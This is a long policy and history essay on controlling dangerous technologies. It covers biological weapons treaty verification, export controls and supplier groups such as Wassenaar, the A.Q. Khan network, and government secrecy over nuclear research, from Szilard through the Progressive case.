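The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members, almost as many as the chemical treaty's 193, but it has no inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but nobody verifies these declarations. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

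The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Soon after signing, it set up a network of ostensibly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Including the military laboratories, the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Foreign governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

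A warning had come in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least sixty-six people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The Soviet explanation was hard to dismiss because livestock get anthrax naturally and people can catch it from their meat. Outside scientists could not visit until the 1990s, when they found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

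Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems. The argument has some force, since the ban may have made Western governments less watchful. But the United States had decided to end its own biological weapons programme before the treaty existed, so it gave up little by signing. By contrast, Richard Guthrie, an analyst who reports on the treaty's meetings, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This is also hard to prove, because some governments gave up these weapons after concluding that they had almost no military use.

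### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet disclosures, members tried to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made random visits to some of these sites and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any further talks based on it, which ended the negotiation.

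American officials gave three reasons. Visits could expose the trade secrets of biotechnology companies, whose value often lies in a single strain or process. Inspectors could also learn which diseases the country's biodefence programme had prepared for, and therefore which it had not. Even if countries accepted these risks, the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who could leave a laboratory off the declaration or clean it before a visit.

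The worry about biodefence was at least partly real. American agencies had recently run secret projects to test a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and to build a small production plant from commercially available parts. The government considered this work defensive, but a foreign inspector might well have disagreed, since the treaty permits or forbids such work depending on its purpose.

The protocol's supporters, among them most of America's European allies, replied that nobody expected certainty. Declarations and visits would make cheating harder, they said, and a false declaration would itself be evidence. The supporters also had reason to resent the complaint that detection was weak, because negotiators had softened the visits partly to meet American concerns about secrecy. Meanwhile, Iran and several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen the export restrictions of the Australia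 Group, a club of supplier states.

The American argument about detection was largely right. A nuclear inspector can ask where eight kilograms of plutonium went, but a biological inspector would learn almost nothing from a missing vial of bacteria about how much a country could produce. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours. A government can therefore destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it afterwards, in fermenters that also make vaccines. But the difficulty of detection does not show that having no visits was better than having weak ones, and the United States offered no inspection system of its own that would have detected more.

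### Geneva in 2026

The members did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Guthrie reports that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of the group's final report. That figure overstates the progress, because the group decides by consensus and no part binds anyone until all members accept the whole. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification.

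The final session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If adopted, the draft would create a scientific advisory body, a mechanism for technical aid to poorer members, and another working group to continue discussing verification, but no inspectorate.

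### Why chemistry got inspectors

Vaynman and Volpe gave chemistry and modern biology identical scores, so they attribute the differences between the treaties to industry instead. Chemical companies were already used to government inspectors, had few secrets left by the 1990s, and helped write procedures that protected those that remained. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and fought inspections.

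Opposition from biotechnology firms helps explain why talks on inspections failed in 2001, but it can hardly explain why the 1972 biological weapons treaty had none. Commercial genetic engineering grew out of a technique that dates from 1973, and the first engineered drug won American approval in 1982. Cold War politics explains the omission better. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and the United States did not press for them because it saw little military value in germ weapons and assumed the Soviet Union agreed. Negotiators had separated biological from chemical weapons around 1970, partly because they thought only a chemical ban needed verification. The Soviet Union did not accept mandatory chemical inspections until 1987, so a chemical treaty finished in 1972 would probably have had no inspectors either.

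The biological talks failed again after the Cold War partly because of politics, but also because inspections can settle less in biology than in chemistry. A chemical plant and a vaccine factory look equally ambiguous from outside. Once inside, however, inspectors who find sarin residue in a pesticide plant can rule out most innocent explanations, while a veterinary laboratory has many legitimate reasons to hold anthrax. Chemical stockpiles are also harder to hide because they take up space, as Syria's 1,300 tonnes did. A government therefore gets more in return for the secrets it exposes during a chemical inspection than during a biological one.

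Biological inspection can still work if inspectors have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. United Nations inspectors traced its imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and found that it had bought tonnes more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. But the 2001 protocol offered nothing comparable to the access these inspectors had. They could examine sites, documents and suppliers' records for years, under terms that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country.

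## Export controls and supplier groups

Iraq bought growth medium for its biological weapons and parts for its centrifuges from foreign companies. Those companies' governments could have stopped the sales by denying export licences. A government can refuse a licence without the cooperation of the buyer's country, which inspectors usually need. But refusal achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from another supplier.

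### One licence decision

Harris and colleagues cite pressure gauges as an ordinary industrial product that can also help run a centrifuge plant. When an American company receives an order for such gauges from a factory abroad, it first looks for them on the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's licensing office, maintains the list. Each entry describes an item by technical features, such as accuracy and material, and gives one or more reasons for controlling it. For these gauges, the reason is the spread of nuclear weapons. BIS lets companies classify their products themselves but holds them responsible for doing so correctly.

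The company then checks the destination on the Country Chart, a table with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. BIS's General Prohibition One requires a licence if the chart marks that country for any of the gauge's listed reasons for control, unless an exception applies. The company could therefore ship the gauge to Germany without a licence but would need one for Pakistan.

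The buyer and the intended use matter even for goods that are not on the list. A slightly less accurate gauge might fall into the residual category called EAR99. Staff guidance from RPI, an American technical university, explains that items in this category normally need no licence. But catch-all controls require a licence for any item if the exporter knows that it will go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or if the government has restricted sales to that buyer. BIS tells exporters to check each of these prohibitions before shipping anything. Without catch-all controls, buyers for a weapons programme could use the published list to order equipment just below each threshold.

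Catch-all controls depend heavily on what the exporter knows, and a buyer who wants gauges for centrifuges will probably claim a civilian use, such as a dairy. American rules therefore treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and officials who have intelligence about a buyer can tell the exporter that a particular sale needs a licence.

If the company applies for a licence, BIS has nine days for a first review, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS. BIS may then consult other departments, which the congressional auditors at GAO identify as Defense, Energy and State. They have thirty days to reply. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must settle the case or refer it to the president within ninety days, not counting the time the applicant takes to answer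 questions. The licence may forbid the buyer to resell the gauges.

Officials sometimes visit a buyer before a shipment to check that the company is what it claims to be, and afterwards to check that the goods are where they should be. The State Department does this for military goods through its Blue Lantern programme. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 had unfavourable results, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials tend to pick suspicious cases, so the rate for all exports is probably much lower. The visits need the cooperation of the buyer's government, so they are hardest to carry out in the countries officials worry about most.

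BIS approved 85 per cent of the nearly 38,000 export licence applications it processed in fiscal 2023, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). This high approval rate does not show that the system is lax, because companies seldom apply for sales they expect officials to refuse. The government also learns who is buying what, even from the applications it approves.

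The system has become slower since then. The average processing time for applications rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, although BIS told Congress that it had processed that year's roughly 30,500 applications "expeditiously". In July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to BIS that attributed part of the delay to the Commerce Department's loss of about a fifth of its staff. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, only 30 per cent of respondents thought BIS kept to its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. These companies have an interest in faster licences, but the official averages support their complaint.

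### From CoCom to Wassenaar

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which tried to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but a member that wanted to make an exception for a sensitive item needed the consent of all the others, so any member could block the sale. Each government enforced the rules itself. In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union equipment for shaping submarine propellers, although both countries belonged to CoCom.

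CoCom lost its main target when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its seventeen members began to negotiate a successor in November 1993 and closed CoCom the following March. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates the agreement on the new body to December 1995. Its head of secretariat, Molnár (2026), recalled in *General Debate Statement* that the Wassenaar Arrangement had thirty-three founding states. Russia was one of them. Wassenaar has no equivalent of CoCom's veto over sales. Members agree on a list of items to control and then decide each licence application for themselves.

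Other supplier groups formed in response to specific events. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran led to the Australia Group.

| Group | Founded | What it covers | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
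| CoCom | 1949 (closed 1994) | Military and advanced industrial technology | Target, as part of the Soviet Union | Target |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material, equipment and technology | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | Not a member | Applied, not admitted |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones that could carry such weapons, and their parts | Member | Applied, not admitted |
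| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods, including encryption | Member | Applied, not admitted |

None of the four surviving groups can compel its members to do anything, and a member that ignores the guidelines may face complaints but no penalty. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and disarmament, describes the groups as informal bodies that work by consensus. Their lists become legally binding when governments write them into their own laws, as the European Union does for all its members. Many countries outside the groups also copy the lists.

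Suppliers can also set the guidelines aside for political reasons. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to a nuclear test by India, and the group has a rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from that rule.

### Russia's veto

The consensus requirement became a more serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has since used its vote to block additions to the Wassenaar list, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, and SIPRI reports that Russia has done the same in the nuclear and missile groups. Russia has also obstructed new members, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*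 (2025). The other members cannot easily expel Russia because removing it would require Russia's own vote, as the trade publication WorldECR (2024) noted.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still updates its control lists. At their December 2025 meeting, its forty-two members revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and removed underwater vision systems that they no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). These changes were mostly clarifications and relaxations. The Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, recently tightened its controls on machines that make DNA chains, lowering the threshold from 1,500 bases to 500. One comparison proves little, but it suggests that Russia's vote does more to explain the lack of tightening at Wassenaar than any general loss of interest in stricter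 lists.

Other governments can act outside Wassenaar despite Russia's veto. France, Germany, the Netherlands and several other European countries adopted national controls on new technologies. In 2025 the European Union added its own entries for quantum computers and very fast chips. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) attributes this to the lack of unanimity in the supplier groups. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reported that the EU published further entries on 19 November 2026 for data-centre chips and the equipment that makes semiconductors. The United States had created a licence exception in September 2024 for countries with equivalent controls on such items.

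SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a growing number of states adopting controls that members had proposed and discussed at Wassenaar, so the meetings remain useful even when they produce no agreed text. But these national lists differ in wording and coverage, so a company may need a licence in one country for something it could export from another without one. Countries that simply copy the Wassenaar list will miss the new entries.

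The groups may suffer as much from reduced American interest as from Russian obstruction. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, and the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. China has in turn restricted exports of critical minerals to put pressure on the United States and Japan. SIPRI worries that using controls this way will make all export controls look like economic weapons. The concern has some merit, because the groups' lists depend on governments believing that the lists serve a common purpose, and a country has little reason to help enforce a control it sees as an attempt to hold back its industry.

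### When other suppliers appear

Foreign availability means that a comparable product is available from a supplier not subject to the control. When officials refuse an export license in such a case, the exporter loses a sale, but the buyer is only inconvenienced. The refusal can also send new customers to foreign suppliers, whose added revenue helps fund better products. A control imposed by one country is therefore likely to weaken over time, and may weaken faster the more strictly officials apply it.

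Export controls can lead customers to buy from foreign suppliers instead. In 1999 the United States began to license commercial satellites as weapons, after American companies had given China information that might help its rockets. A European manufacturer then advertised satellites without American parts, which China could launch. American manufacturers blamed the controls for lost business, probably with reason, though foreign competition was growing anyway. The United States moved most commercial communications satellites back under looser rules in 2014. Slow licensing can also lose sales, though to a lesser degree, because a customer who has waited a year for an answer may order elsewhere. The American limits on selling AI chips to China also face the objection that they drive customers to other suppliers.

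Far more countries can make parts for nuclear plants than have nuclear weapons. Harris and colleagues cite an estimate that about 110 countries can make at least some of the non-nuclear components. Their abilities vary, and a country that makes ordinary valves may be unable to make the best gauges. But these differences tend to shrink over time. Robert Rosner, a physicist who wrote the preface to the same volume, observes that manufacturing once considered high-precision is now routine, and that a well-funded terrorist group could afford a workshop of precision machine tools.

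Officials who write control lists raise the thresholds when controlled products become common. The European list of November 2026, for example, raised the power threshold for one common class of industrial laser from one kilowatt to two. Such changes are sensible because they leave officials more time to review unusual products. By making them, officials also admit, in effect, that controlling the older product was no longer worthwhile.

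### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor of Urenco, an enrichment company that British, Dutch and German partners founded in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. He left in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan then built an enrichment plant with equipment bought through intermediaries in several countries, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

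Khan and his associates gradually turned this buying operation into a selling one. By the late 1990s they could offer governments weapon designs and whole centrifuges, and their main customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

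The supplier groups had assumed that sensitive equipment would come from a few industrial countries, all of them members. Malaysia belonged to none of the groups and did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010. Braun and Chyba call this kind of trade among developing countries "second-tier proliferation" and consider it a strong challenge to supply controls. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every country, including those outside the supplier groups, to control exports of items related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many governments had neither trained officials nor a working licensing office, which made the requirement hard to carry out.

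Export controls failed to stop the network for more than two decades. Libya bought much of what it needed but never had a working enrichment plant. Pakistan, which had a large scientific establishment and strong reasons to want the bomb after India defeated it in 1971, succeeded with equipment it often had to obtain covertly. The controls made the task harder for both countries, but their results seem to have differed mainly because Pakistan could do more with the equipment it obtained.

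### Can a country build centrifuges alone?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all countries could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. The machine's design has hardly changed since then, while ordinary workshops have improved a great deal. Kemp thought the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

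His evidence comes from the history of centrifuge programmes and from once-secret American and British government studies. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, says that he and his colleagues studied twenty-one programmes and talked to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with only "a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that thirteen of twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. The difference hardly affects the argument, since on either count most of the programmes succeeded with few resources or without outside help.

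These programmes give weaker support to the claim about "nearly all" countries. Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges independently, but both had strong engineering industries, so their success is little evidence of what a much poorer country could do. A country also has to make many centrifuges, connect them and keep them running. Kemp accepts that organisation can be an obstacle. He names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their politics and bureaucracy, and grants that controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse.

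Kemp also does not want to abolish export controls, which still limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other routes to a bomb. Urenco's early centrifuges did at most one unit of separation work a year, while its later ones approached a hundred. A country that can make only simple machines therefore needs many more of them, which takes time and money and leaves more for foreign intelligence to find. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, agrees with Kemp that controls can delay a country but not stop it. The delay can still be worthwhile if governments use it to persuade the country not to build a bomb.

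Defenders also argue that controls expose a government's intentions. A government that only wants reactor fuel can usually buy it openly, so one that orders gauges through a chain of intermediaries reveals that it wants something more. The intelligence that led to the Libyan shipment is a good example of this benefit, but the benefit lasts only while weapons programmes buy abroad. If Kemp is right, strict enough controls could persuade a government to make simple centrifuges at home. There would then be no suspicious orders to trace, and small centrifuge plants are very hard to detect by other means.

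### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In the RAND Corporation study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts only ten countries that have built them, although dozens could have. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, which leaves nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

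Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than Kennedy warned, perhaps because he overestimated how many governments wanted them. People often credit export controls and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but controls on supply cannot explain why a country that already had the technology stopped short, as Sweden did when it gave up its active weapons research programme in the 1960s. Kemp thinks most capable countries are content to know they could build a weapon if they needed one, and value their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than an arsenal.

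Alliances also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb of their own and more to lose by trying to build one. South Korea had the same protection but started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. It agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 after the United States warned that it would put their whole relationship at risk.

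Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* compares the South Korean case with American efforts of the same period in Iran, Pakistan and West Germany, and concludes that optimism about American powers of persuasion is misplaced. West Germany went ahead with its sale of nuclear technology to Brazil. France withdrew from a similar contract with Pakistan in 1978, but by then Pakistan was already working on another route, using centrifuges. Refusal worked in South Korea because the country depended on the United States for its defence and had much more to lose than a reprocessing plant.

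The treaty probably reduced demand as well, because a government can give up the bomb more easily if its neighbours do the same. Jenkins argues that members see a shared security benefit in maintaining the treaty. He counts only nine members known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and writes that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a weapon. North Korea does not fit this tally, since it joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first test. Even with that correction, the number is small for a treaty that nearly every country has joined.

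Nobody can know how many more countries would have acquired nuclear weapons without export controls. The cases suggest that controls had the least effect on rich countries that did not want the bomb and on determined ones, such as Pakistan and North Korea, that would accept almost any hardship to get it. Controls probably mattered most for governments like Libya's, which had money and ambition but little industry. Libya first sought nuclear weapons around 1970 and still had none when it gave up in 2003, by which time its leaders wanted sanctions lifted more than they wanted the bomb.

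## Secrecy and control of publication

Libya's government could buy centrifuge parts but had too few people who could make them work. Restricting knowledge is therefore another way to control a technology, and physicists tried it before governments took much interest. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled to England from Nazi Germany, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists suspected Szilard of wanting money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the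 mechanisms he then had in mind.

### Szilard's campaign, 1939–40

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If the split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction improbable and considered publication basic to the morality of science.

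Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that nobody publish if splitting uranium turned out to release neutrons. In Weart's vaguer summary of the letter, Szilard wrote that steps might be needed, that nobody had decided anything, and that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks. In March Joliot's group published its finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

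The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and they finished their papers as German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay them. Szilard's friends then canvassed other laboratories. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain promised support, as did a group in Washington, and Niels Bohr agreed although he doubted that secrecy could work. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

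Joliot refused in April. He believed in openness among scientists, and as far as he knew the request came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed for work on nuclear power. The group also doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of German hands. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the key finding, so the secret seemed to be out. On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases. Weart credits this paper with setting off official uranium research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

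Resistance to secrecy weakened once the war began. British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission in September 1939, while Americans continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940. He then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had let the 1939 papers go to print, asked him to.

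In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on a new element made from uranium, an important step towards plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors for all papers on fission before they printed them. The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit's committee was deciding what Americans could publish on fission, without a government order. Breit had told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

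The graphite measurement later became the best-known example used to argue that this secrecy mattered. Most reactors need a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that graphite absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a similar judgement by Arvin Quist, a historian of American classification.

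The historian Mark Walker has disputed this account. He found that German army officials learned that impurities could explain the bad measurement, but still judged pure graphite more expensive than heavy water. If he is right, they would have learned little they needed from Fermi's figure. Even with a reactor, Germany would have needed years of industrial effort to build a bomb. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans no longer published on fission, inferred a secret weapons project and wrote to Stalin.

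### Secret from creation

Congress carried the wartime secrecy into peacetime with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a legal category, Restricted Data, which Quist (2002) describes in *Security Classification of Information* as a continuation of the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. Under the revised act of 1954, the category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the enriched uranium and plutonium they need, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Information leaves the category only if officials declassify it.

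Most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen produced it. The newspaper lawyer Goodale pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government can ask a court to stop a publication without showing that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. The government last classified privately produced nuclear information in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021). The historian Wellerstein argued in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022) that even a president probably cannot declassify Restricted Data alone.

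This rule suits a government that fears discoveries made outside its own laboratories, because it applies before any official has heard of them. But private researchers may not know that a calculation is secret, and the government can hardly protect a document it has never seen.

### Patent secrecy orders

An American patent application must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so patent officials see many sensitive ideas before the public does. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, they compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send some to other agencies, mostly military ones. If an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office issues a secrecy order. The inventor then has to wait for the patent and can face a fine or prison for disclosing the invention. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed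 indefinitely.

Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the current list of subjects is itself secret. The 1971 version, the latest one available in readable form, included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's yearly figures:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New orders on private inventors |
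|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The number of secrecy orders in effect grows because agencies lift few of them. The video *Your patent sucks* reports that the total reached 6,543 in 2025, with eighteen new orders on private inventors. Most orders apply to inventions by the government or its contractors, and the Navy and Air Force requested more than three-quarters of the new orders in 2024. Many orders impose less than full secrecy. The mildest of the three types described in the Federal Register (2025) forbids only disclosures that would break export law, and it made up 145 of the 356 new orders in 2024.

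Inventors can ask for compensation, but Nestor cites a 1980 congressional report that called this right "more illusory than real". The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists one settlement from 2015, in which two inventors who had sued the Air Force received $63,000.

Some of the best evidence on whether secrecy orders work comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued about 11,000 of them, nearly all of which it lifted once the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found in a 2019 working paper that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. A modern order may come too late, because American law lets inventors publish first and apply for a patent within a year. Nestor argues that reforms in force since 2013 have widened this allowance, particularly for publication abroad.

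### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to learn how much protection the secrecy of bomb designs provided. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources. It chose two men who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. The participants could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information.

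The physicists communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because a facial expression might have told them they were on the right track. They submitted their final design for a hypothetical test in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, reports the conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. An experienced designer told the physicists that their bomb would have exploded with a force similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

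The experiment suggests that keeping designs secret offers little protection against a government with good physicists, but it is weaker evidence about anyone else. James Frank, the weapon designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they never had to build one or produce the material for it. The Energy Department still withholds the list of public sources they used, presumably because it would save another team much of the search.

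### The Progressive case

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said all his information came from unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court to stop the article because it contained Restricted Data. American courts very rarely impose prior restraint, which means forbidding a publication in advance, because the First Amendment protects freedom of the press. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless issued the order in March.

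In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) doubted that a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he found ideas in it that he could not find in public sources, and thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing the bomb. He reasoned that a wrongful ban on the article could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

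The defence then pointed out that two government reports containing the article's main ideas had been open to the public in the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years, because officials had declassified them by mistake. In June, Warren (1979) ruled in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that the mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, and he kept the ban in place. He admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them.

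The dispute encouraged others to publish. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter listing public sources for the supposed secret, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government gave up, the appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

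The case ended before a higher court could decide whether the "born classified" rule is constitutional. Mark and Scher consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable model for classifying dangerous AI research, but they expect courts to require proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Even if a government could prove such a threat, suing would draw attention to the material it wanted to keep secret. By suing in 1979, officials told readers that Morland's account was worth suppressing and gave others a reason to look for his sources.

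The harm Warren feared is hard to find in the record. Since 1979, only India and North Korea have announced new hydrogen bomb tests, and many outside experts doubt the Indian claim. The article may have helped one of them, but it did not enable every medium-sized country that wanted a hydrogen bomb to build one.

### What written instructions leave out

Research on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and personal teaching rather than from written instructions, supports Warren's point about skilled scientists. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapon designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers relied on judgement that took years to acquire, such as how far to trust a computer's prediction of an explosion, and senior designers reviewed the proposals of junior ones.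 MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons could to some extent be "uninvented".

They also noted that the Soviet Union and Britain needed years to build their first bombs, even though the Soviet Union had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, and Britain had scientists who had worked there. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, so the delays can't be attributed to missing know-how alone. A later American case isolates that problem better. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. GAO reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had left. Engineers took years to recover the process.

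Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar argument about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Microbes respond to small differences in handling, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another. A new Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had written procedures and experienced staff but still needed about five years to produce an anthrax weapon. She also blames poor management and secrecy within weapons programmes. The secrecy that hides a programme from foreigners also makes it less competent, because scientists learn slowly when they cannot discuss their failures with colleagues.

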